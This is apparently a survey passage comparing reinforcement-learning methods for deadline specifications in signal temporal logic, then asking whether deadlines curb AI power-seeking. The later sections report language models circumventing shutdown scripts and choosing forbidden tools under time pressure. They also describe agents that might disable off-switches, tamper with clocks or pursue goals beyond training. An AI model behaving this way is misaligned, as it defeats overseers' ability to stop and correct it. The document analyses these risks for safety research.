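A single score at the end of a run gives the agent little guidance on long tasks. Meng and colleagues' method, TGPO (temporal grounded policy optimization), adds rewards along the way by choosing in advance when each part of the task should happen. For example, F[0,160] A ∧ F[0,160] B requires visits to A and B in either order. TGPO might schedule A at time 35 and B at time 120, which gives the agent an ordered list of subgoals. The agent is rewarded for getting closer to the current subgoal, for reaching it and for completing the list, and is penalized for entering forbidden regions. It also receives the robustness as a reward at the end of the run.

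One policy learns to follow many schedules because its input includes the chosen times. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the return of a schedule from the starting state. During training, the method draws some schedules at random, some from those with high predicted returns, and some from the best it has tried. At run time, the agent follows the schedule with the highest predicted return.

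The tests covered five simulated systems with ten formulas each and seven training runs per formula. Episodes lasted 100 steps, or 200 for the four-legged "ant".

| System | TGPO success rate | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Point moving in a plane | 87.5 percent | 84.1 percent for the best, which stores recent states |
| Quadrotor | 86.5 percent | mostly below 10 percent |
| Ant with 29 state variables | 61.6 percent | mostly below 10 percent |

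The other methods had ten attempts from each starting position and kept the most robust one, while TGPO had a single attempt. Meng and colleagues also tested TGPO on the moving point with parts of the method removed. With robustness as the only reward, success fell to 11.7 percent. Adding the penalty for forbidden regions raised it to 46.9 percent, and adding the distance reward raised it to 84.6 percent. This weakens the claim that robustness gives dense feedback. Robustness grades every run, but it is computed from maximums and minimums, which often depend on a single moment, so the agent gets no guidance about the rest of the run. Success was also lower when the critic alone chose the schedules (53.8 percent) than when they were chosen at random (80.3 percent), probably because an untrained critic steers the agent away from good schedules.

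A schedule is stricter than the formula it comes from. If a robot is scheduled to reach A at time 35 but arrives at 36, it has still met the formula's deadline of 160, but it gets no credit for progress and its list of subgoals does not advance. Meng and colleagues assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result, so the method would have difficulty with a robot waiting for an unpredictable lift. TGPO handles neither "or" nor recurring deadlines of the form G(F …), and the tests used at most five time variables.

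### Formulas as events in a reward machine

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues keep the reward machine and use STL formulas as the events that move it from state to state. A formula's final robustness is unknown halfway through a run, so a monitor computes lower and upper bounds from what has happened so far. In the first run of the earlier table, the bounds at time 2 are 0.3 and 1, because 1 − d has already reached 0.3 and can never exceed 1. Since the lower bound is positive, the machine can reward the delivery at time 2 without waiting for the deadline. In the second run, the lower bound stays negative until time 5.

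Gómez Ruiz and colleagues recommend short formulas for events, because the bounds on a long formula are not very informative until late in the run, and long formulas for evaluating finished episodes. They compared the method with plain PPO in a grid world where the agent had to fetch a key and open a door, with five training runs at each grid size. The two methods performed equally well on the 7 × 7 grid. On the 12 × 12 grid, the new method took an average of 27 steps per episode and plain PPO took 926, because most of its agents failed. The new method's agent also received a reward for picking up the key and could see the machine's state, so an ordinary reward machine might have done just as well.

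The cart-pole test makes fuller use of STL. The agent had to balance a pole on a cart while driving to region A and then to region B, where it had to stay. Since it earned 2 per step after reaching A and 10 per step in B, some agents settled for A. A second machine ended the episode when this formula became true:

F[100,200] G[0,300] (x < 0)

The formula describes a bad habit in which the cart stays on A's side of the track for 300 steps in a row, starting between steps 100 and 200. Some of the ten training runs stalled at a total reward of about 800 without the formula, while all ten reached about 3,000 with it. The designers had to notice the habit before they could write the formula, and the paper proves nothing about the resulting policies.

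### Copies of a one-clock automaton

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* instead compiles the whole formula, using one-clock alternating timed automata, which can split into copies. At an "or", one of the copies must accept the run, and the agent uses an extra action to pick which one to follow. At an "and", every copy must accept. A requirement such as "whenever you leave the region, return within 1 time unit" therefore doesn't need a fixed number of clocks, because each departure creates a new copy whose clock starts at 0. The environment is an SMDP, and at each observation every clock advances by the time that has actually passed.

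The reward machine stores the copies, their clock values and a weight for each of their states. The weights always add up to 1, and the reward at each step is proportional to the total weight in accepting states. The weights depend on the margins, as if the measurements were noisy. In the paper's example, the region runs from 3 to 5, and a position on the boundary counts as half inside.

1. The robot is at 3.1, just inside. A weight of 0.6 counts as inside and 0.4 as outside. Half of the 0.4 goes on watching for later departures, and the other 0.2 moves to a new copy that waits for the robot's return.
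2. After 0.9 time units, the robot is at 5, on the boundary. Half of the waiting 0.2 counts as having returned.
3. After another 0.3 units, the robot is well inside, but the copy's clock shows 1.2. The remaining 0.1 has missed the deadline and moves to a failure state for good, so no later reward can exceed 90 percent of the maximum.

The paper proves that a policy with an expected return of 1, the maximum, satisfies the formula with probability 1. It also describes the return as a lower bound on the satisfaction probability, but splitting the weights invalidates that bound. Suppose a robot must return to base within 30 steps of every visit to a target, and it misses one of these deadlines. The robot loses half of the weight but keeps collecting reward on the other half, even though the run has violated the formula. The designer therefore can't infer from a return of 0.9 how often the agent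 succeeds.

The experiments used five simulated environments, including cart-pole, several robot arms and a robotic hand. The agent had to move a measured position above 3 and then below −3 while staying between −6 and 6. In the harder version, it also had to return to the range from −2 to 2 within 30 steps of each visit. The experiments compared the new method with agents trained on robustness that saw their last 5, 50 or 500 measurements or had a recurrent network as memory. After 400,000 steps, the new method reached perfect or nearly perfect satisfaction on the harder task. The other agents did much worse on it than on the version without the 30-step limit.

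These agents differed in both memory and reward, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the difference in results. A variant that classified each measurement only as inside or outside satisfied the formula about as often, but with smaller margins. The simulators also advance in equal time steps, so the tests provide little evidence about the varying durations that the SMDP allows.

### Tubes around a path

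Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, remove the formula from the learning problem altogether. Before training, a separate program computes a spatiotemporal tube, which is a set of permitted states for each moment, chosen so that any path inside the tube satisfies the formula. For a round tube with centre c(t) and radius r(t), the reward at time t is

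k · (r(t) − ‖x(t) − c(t)‖)

where k is a positive constant. The reward is highest at the centre and negative outside. It depends only on the current state and the time, so a learner that sees the time needs no history.

Staying in the tube is sufficient for success but not necessary. Suppose the delivery robot's tube has a radius of 0.9 metres and a centre that moves steadily from the depot to the goal in 5 time units. At time 2, the first run in the earlier table is 0.7 metres from the goal, while the centre is still 6 metres from it, so the robot is 5.3 metres ahead of the centre. With k = 1, its reward is 0.9 − 5.3 = −4.4, which penalises it heavily for being early.

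The three case studies are simulations:

- A wheeled robot had to be in one region from 15 to 20 seconds, reach another between 33 and 35 seconds, and avoid two obstacles. Computing the tube took about a minute and training took about an hour.
- A cart had to swing its pole upright within 5 seconds and keep it there, while visiting one region from 10 to 12 seconds and another from 18 to 20.
- A spacecraft had to reach one of two regions between 7 and 8 seconds and a third between 14 and 15. It stayed within its control limit, which an earlier controller based on tubes had exceeded.

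The cart slipped slightly out of its tube between 10 and 12 seconds, then recovered. Jagabathula and colleagues present this recovery as an advantage over controllers that fail completely at the tube's edge, but they acknowledge that such a slip could cause a collision. They show example trajectories but no success rates over repeated runs.

### Two claims to cover all of STL

The last two methods are both presented as handling the full logic, but in different senses. The automaton method accepts formulas with any nesting, including ones without time limits. Its list of copies can grow without bound, so the experiments capped it at 50 entries and treated any further ones as failures. A formula that creates more than 50 obligations at once therefore exceeds the method as tested, even though the theory covers it. The tube method has no such list, but it works only for missions of fixed length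 and depends on another program to find a tube that the robot can physically follow. When the formula contains an "or", that program may also have to choose a branch before the robot starts. For example, the spacecraft's first two regions have a gap between them, so a single box-shaped tube can pass through only one.

| Method | What the agent keeps track of | What the paper proves |
|---|---|---|
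| Meng and colleagues | time, schedule and progress | no guarantee |
| Gómez Ruiz and colleagues | machine state and, optionally, margins of short formulas | no guarantee |
| *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* | list of copies with clocks and weights | a return of 1 implies satisfaction with probability 1 |
| Jagabathula and colleagues | time | staying in the tube implies satisfaction |

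Neither theorem guarantees that training will produce a policy to which it applies. The theorem about tubes follows directly from the definition of a tube, and the paper does not prove that the learner stays inside one. The theorem about returns requires a perfect score, which a finite number of test runs cannot confirm. No experiment compares the two methods on the same task, so their relative performance is unknown.

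## Whether deadlines limit harmful incentives

The deadline helps the customer, who wants the parcel on time, but some AI safety researchers think deadlines could also limit harmful incentives. They worry that a capable AI system would seek power, meaning control over things like money, computers or people's decisions, because power helps with almost any goal. It might also resist shutdown, since it can't pursue its goal once it is off. This idea is called instrumental convergence. For example, a skilled enough delivery robot with no deadline might have reason to take over the building's lifts to make an eventual delivery more likely, but with only five minutes left it probably wouldn't have time.

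The argument that a time-bounded objective makes a capable system safer has four premises:

1. The system pursues the objective as its designers specified it.
2. Nothing after the deadline counts towards that objective.
3. Gaining power pays off mostly after the deadline.
4. The system's deadline is measured reliably.

If all four are true, the system gains little by seeking power. The researcher davidad relies on this reasoning in *A list of core AI safety problems*, which proposes a shutdown timer in place of a shutdown button. The system stops at a set time, and people can change course before they start it again. An attempt to gain power would have to benefit the system before the timer runs out. The most capable systems would stay inside a sealed computing environment and supply only plans for bounded tasks over finite time horizons.

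Designers can build such a timer into the reward. Suppose the system loses C · B if it is still on after the deadline, where B is the difference between the most and the least it can earn before the deadline. A policy that leaves the system on with probability q loses qCB on average, and before the deadline it can earn at most B more than a policy that always shuts down in time. If certain shutdown is possible, the best policy therefore has q ≤ 1/C. For the delivery robot, B is 1, so with a penalty of 100, the best policy leaves at most a 1 percent chance that the robot is still on after the deadline.

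*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains a result by Krakovna and Kramar about an agent that can either shut down or move to a state to which it can keep returning. For any reward function that favours shutdown, swapping the rewards of the "off" state and the recurring state produces a function that favours staying on, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1. The proof needs an agent that gives weight to the distant future, and a short deadline removes that condition. Thorstad doubts that the theorem reveals much about real systems, because it treats every reward function that fits the training data as equally likely to be learned. If Thorstad is right, the incentive to avoid shutdown, which a deadline is meant to limit, may be weaker than many researchers fear.

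### An agent confined to one episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) formalises this argument as a theorem about an idealised agent. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, the operator types replies and rewards, and the agent maximises its reward for the current episode only. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn 0. The agent's reward for the episode is therefore fixed before its text can affect the outside world.

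The agent also has to believe that its reward is the number the operator typed. Cohen and colleagues point out that it could instead believe its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory. Both theories fit the agent's experience as long as nobody has altered the memory. An agent that believed the second theory could see a gain in tricking the operator into starting something outside that later changes the stored number. The design therefore penalises theories that need more memory to predict what happens during an episode.

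As this penalty grows, the probability approaches 1 that the agent eventually settles on theories in which outside events that it causes can't affect the current episode's reward. The result depends on several assumptions:

- No information leaves the room while the door is closed.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
- The true environment is among the theories that the agent considers.
- Any sufficiently accurate theory that makes outside influence worthwhile needs more memory than the true one.

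The evidence for the memory assumption is indirect. Among the better agents on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. The theorem describes only what happens eventually, and Cohen and colleagues offer an informal argument for earlier episodes. Nobody could run the agent, because it would have to simulate the whole world many times. An AI agent that browses the web or runs code lacks the protection of the room, since it affects the outside world while still earning reward.

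### Goals that reach beyond training

A system trained on a reward with a deadline may still learn a goal without one. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the example of a model that has five minutes to solve each maths problem but might learn to care about the problem being solved at any time. Training corrects this only when pursuing the wider goal lowers the reward. The model gets a low score if it spends its five minutes writing an open letter that asks the world to solve the problem within the next century, but if it works on the problem itself, it gets the same score as a model that cares only about the next five minutes.

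The two models could behave differently if they later have an opportunity to gain from waiting. Designers can create such opportunities during training and penalise models that take them. Carlsmith expects shorter training tasks to reduce the risk that a model will perform well merely to gain power later, but not to eliminate it.

The training code can also undermine the deadline by treating it as a truncation instead of a termination, because the agent then learns to value what happens afterwards.

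Short episodes also don't necessarily limit what the agent can do. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a policy trained on nearby goals can become better at reaching distant ones, and demonstrates this in simulations. The result doesn't address motivation, but it means that designers can't assume a system trained on short tasks is incapable of long ones.

### Harm after the deadline

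Even if the system learns exactly the right objective, what happens after the deadline does not affect its reward. A robot that must satisfy F≤5 goal earns the same reward of 1 whether or not it leaves a trolley blocking the fire exit. Someone with longer-term plans could also offer to help the robot meet its deadline in return for a favour that does damage later. If the quickest way to finish is to start another program that has no time limit, the objective gives the robot no reason to switch that program off.

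Cohen and colleagues consider a case in which the agent threatens outside damage unless the operator gives it a high reward. The agent would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. They think the danger is small because the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can respond by doing nothing.

The usual reply is to add a safety condition that outlasts the deadline, as in

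F≤5 goal ∧ G ¬blocked

where "blocked" marks a blocked fire exit. But this makes the future count again. Other people may block the exit next year, and a robot that maximises the probability of the whole formula has reason to stay on and guard it, or to keep people out of the building.

davidad's proposal addresses this in several ways. It caps the score at a probability such as 98 percent, so that a plan which already reaches the cap gains nothing from more control. It also penalises plans that move the world away from the course it would take if no powerful AI system acted. That penalty could lead a system to control people so that they behave as predicted. The proposal therefore treats human behaviour as deeply uncertain, without exact probabilities, so that leaving people alone becomes the best way to limit the worst-case change.

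A plan would leave the sealed environment only if it came with a proof that it is likely enough to meet the specification. davidad accepts that existing verification methods won't scale well to such problems and hopes that AI will help find the proofs. If no proof is good enough, people get no plan, which makes the system less useful but not less safe. Specifying what counts as a catastrophe is harder. One critic gives the example of AI-written arguments that leave people unable to think clearly, a harm that is difficult to define without first settling what good reasoning is.

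### What a system can do in the time it has

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) agrees that short-term objectives weaken the incentive to seek power. A system with little time gains less from deceiving people or acquiring resources, and is more likely to give up power once its task is done. But a very capable system could do a lot of harm in a short time, so safe deadlines get shorter as systems become more capable.

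Whether the budget is measured in time or steps also matters, because a limit on elapsed time does not bound the total work that many systems can do in parallel. Under a four-day limit, 10,000 copies of an agent could put in 960,000 agent-hours, or about 110 years of work for one agent.

A step limit does not restrict how much a system can do in one step. A single command can start a thousand copies of a program or a calculation that runs for a week. A designer who wants to limit a system's influence therefore needs limits on total computation and the number of copies, and a list of permitted actions, as well as a deadline.

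### Haste and resistance to interruption

The objective "reach the reward by T" can give a system a reason to resist interruption before T. Suppose the delivery robot has a 10 percent chance of being switched off at every step, and can disable its switch in one step. If it leaves the switch alone, its best choice is the short route, which succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9² ≈ 0.65. If it disables the switch, it is exposed to the risk of being switched off for only one step.

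| Deadline | Best plan | Success probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | short route at once | 0.65 |
| 3 to 5 steps | disable the switch, then short route | 0.72 |
| 6 steps or more | disable the switch, then slow route | 0.90 |

The deadline removes the robot's incentive to disable its switch only when the robot has just enough time to make the delivery. With a deadline of six steps, the robot gains as much from disabling the switch as it would with no deadline.

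The objective "stop at T" gives a robot no incentive to avoid being switched off early, because switching it off also stops it. On its own, this objective also gives the robot no reason to deliver anything. Requiring the robot to both deliver and stop at T restores the incentive to avoid being switched off, because the robot must stay on until it makes the delivery.

A cap on the success probability helps if an acceptable plan can reach it. If the risk of interruption were only 0.4 percent per step, the robot could take the slow route, leave its switch alone, and succeed with probability 0.98. With davidad's cap, it would gain nothing by disabling the switch, but it would lose nothing either, so the designer would still need a penalty to break the tie. With a 10 percent risk, the robot can't get near 0.98 without disabling the switch, so it still has an incentive to do so.

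Language models have shown some of this behaviour in experiments. In one that Thorstad describes, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions on how to comply eliminated the behaviour in the three models it tested, so unclear priorities may explain much of the resistance.

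*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of unfinished work. It used 150 tasks or sessions, six kinds of request and ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models. The models could check whether a request was genuine. They failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench Verified (programming tasks), 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4 percent on recorded sessions with real developers.

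One request warned that the model had used 95 percent of its token budget and told it to stop immediately. In a smaller set of tests, where the models could not check requests, this warning produced the most non-compliance, at 20.6 percent on SWE-bench and 31.1 percent on Terminal-Bench. The rates for a request from a human overseer were 0.9 and 3.1 percent. One model, Kimi K3, treated the order to stop as a deadline, responding to a budget warning with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

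The requests differed in both wording and stated reason, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a budget. The deadline was also rarely the stated reason for non-compliance. In the main SWE-bench tests, a separate model assigned this reason to 4.2 percent of non-compliant responses, or about 7 in 21,000 tests. More than half of the non-compliant responses gave no justification.

Time pressure may also make unsafe shortcuts more attractive. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) proposes that agents facing deadlines and tight budgets put the task before safety rules. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 979 scenarios, each under six kinds of pressure. Agents could use a safe tool, which always returned errors, or a harmful one that the instructions warned against. Every kind of pressure, including time pressure, made harmful choices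 more common. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, choosing the harmful tool in 79 percent of cases across all six kinds of pressure. The failing safe tool probably contributed to that rate, because waiting would not have helped.

*Instrumental Choices* (2026) found that rule-breaking was rare overall in more realistic tasks whose prompts did little to encourage it. Making a forbidden shortcut more useful, or necessary, increased rule-breaking more than raising the stakes did. A deadline can make a shortcut necessary, as it does for the delivery robot when only 4 steps remain and the safe route takes 5. A designer who wants a deadline to improve safety should therefore check that an acceptable plan fits within it.

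None of these experiments trained otherwise identical systems on short and long episodes and compared how often they sought power. They tested how existing models behave under pressure, but the safety argument is about how models would behave after being trained with a deadline.

### Agents with no preference about run length

Even with a deadline, an agent may prefer a run that lasts until the deadline to one that someone cuts short. This preference gives it an incentive to resist interruption. To remove that incentive, Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* proposes training agents to have no preference between any two runs of different lengths, while still preferring better runs to worse ones of the same length. Such an agent would not give anything up to make its run longer or shorter.

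A short proof shows why indifference is not enough. It considers an agent that prefers a long run earning $2 to a long run earning $1, and compares both with a run that ends earlier.

- If the agent is indifferent between the short run and the $1 run, it must prefer the $2 run to the short one, because indifference gives way to any improvement.
- If it is indifferent between the short run and the $2 run, it must prefer the short run to the $1 run.

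Either way, it sometimes has a reason to influence when it shuts down. Thornley's agent instead has a preferential gap, a lack of preference that remains when one option improves slightly. For example, a person may have no preference between careers as an accountant and a clown, and still have none if one job paid a dollar more.

In the interruption example, disabling the switch takes a step and makes longer runs more likely. An agent with Thornley's preferences would not use a step this way. But if the deadline leaves time to spare, the robot loses nothing by using the step, so designers would need to make disabling the switch use up something else, such as battery charge. Thornley's plan relies on people ensuring that any interference with shutdown leaves the agent at least slightly worse off.

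To train these preferences, Thornley would reduce the reward when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length, which teaches it to vary the length at random. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried this in small grid worlds where agents collected coins and could press a button to delay the end of the run. They measured neutrality as

−Σ Pr(L = l) · log₂ Pr(L = l)

where L is the run's length. With two possible lengths, neutrality is highest, at 1, when each occurs half the time. They also measured how many coins an agent collected relative to the most it could collect in a run of the same length. The trained agents came close to the best possible score on both.

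Thorstad objects that this neutrality means giving up large rewards. In one example, a run lasts 2 steps, or 5 if the agent presses a button, and only the longer run lets it collect both coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button every time, but a neutral agent presses it only half the time, even if the longer run offers a thousand more coins.

The same problem affects deadlines. If the delivery robot shuts down on arrival, a run lasts 5 steps by the slow route and 2 by the short route, so a neutral robot chooses between them at random. With a deadline of 4 steps, its success probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4. If the robot instead stays on after arriving until someone turns it off, runs by either route can have the same length, and the robot can then prefer the route that meets the deadline.

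### Clocks that a system can influence

The argument also fails if a system can change how its time is measured. Carlsmith (2021) mentions a theoretical concern, suggested by Carl Shulman, that an AI system might find ways to stop and restart its internal clock.

Suppose the delivery robot has a deadline of 4 steps and can spend its first step stopping the counter. It can then take the slow route, arrive after 6 steps and receive full reward, whereas it can get at most 0.8 with a working counter. An objective defined by true time would give it no reason to do this, because the parcel would still be late. But a learning agent receives rewards computed from a clock reading, and it can't tell from experience whether the objective depends on true time or on the reading until the reading is wrong. Cohen and colleagues faced the same difficulty in distinguishing typed rewards from stored ones.

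Designers can keep the clock out of the system's reach, for example by running it on separate hardware that also cuts the power at the deadline. Cutting the power limits what the system can do afterwards, even if its goals have no time limit. But it can't undo what the system has already started, and a system with longer-term goals has more reason to act before the deadline.

A reliable clock still leaves some uncertainty. If a system assigns a one-in-a-million chance to time remaining, and continuing carries no penalty, it has an incentive to continue. A penalty for staying on reverses this incentive but can create another. With the penalty of 100 from the timer example, raising the chance of shutdown from 99.9 to 100 percent increases expected reward by 0.1, as much as raising the chance of delivery by 10 percentage points. The robot might take extreme steps to make sure it shuts down.

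The system may also learn a deadline in the wrong unit. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith notes that a model might learn to finish a task within a certain number of clicks or words, because training limited it that way. With real users, who may take days to reply, the same number of clicks could take weeks.

### Renewed deadlines

Much useful work takes longer than any safe deadline would allow. In a 2021 report, Carlsmith expects demand for systems that can run factories, companies and scientific experiments. People could divide such projects into short tasks and review each result, but competition would push them to automate more of the process.

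A chain of short tasks can recreate a long-term objective. Suppose the delivery robot has a 4-step deadline for each parcel, so only the short route is fast enough, and that route succeeds with probability 0.8. The robot can use a spare step to lock other users out of the lift, which raises the success probability of every later delivery to 1. This gains nothing if the objective covers only the current parcel. But if the robot maximises total deliveries and has 100 still to make, it gains 20 deliveries on average, even though each deadline is still 4 steps.

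This requires that something the robot does now affects later tasks, and that the results of those tasks affect what it learns or wants. Designers may create the second condition without noticing. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith discusses a test by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which an agent chooses each day between 1 reward for itself and 10 for the next day's agent. An agent that counts only today's reward should always take the 1. A standard policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly towards actions that earned more, learned to do so.

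Q-learning sometimes learned to give the reward away, even though the experiment set it to ignore later days. In one set of results, two of five agents did so almost 90 percent of the time. This probably happened because Q-learning averages the rewards that followed each choice. An agent that gave the reward away yesterday starts today with 10, and if it gives the reward away again, that 10 is included in the average for giving. The algorithm therefore credits today's choice with a reward that yesterday's choice produced.

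Selection between systems can have the same effect. If a company trains many robots on separate deliveries and keeps the one with the best monthly total, it favours robots that prepare for later deliveries. Krueger and colleagues also found that one form of training by selection favoured cooperation across days.

Resetting the environment and the system's memory after every task breaks the first link, and scoring each task separately helps break the second. davidad's timer adds a human decision at each renewal, but this is a check only if people can recognise a harmful result and are willing to stop. Resets also become less practical as a project grows, because a system that runs a factory for a year needs its stock, records and unfinished work to carry over from one day to the next.
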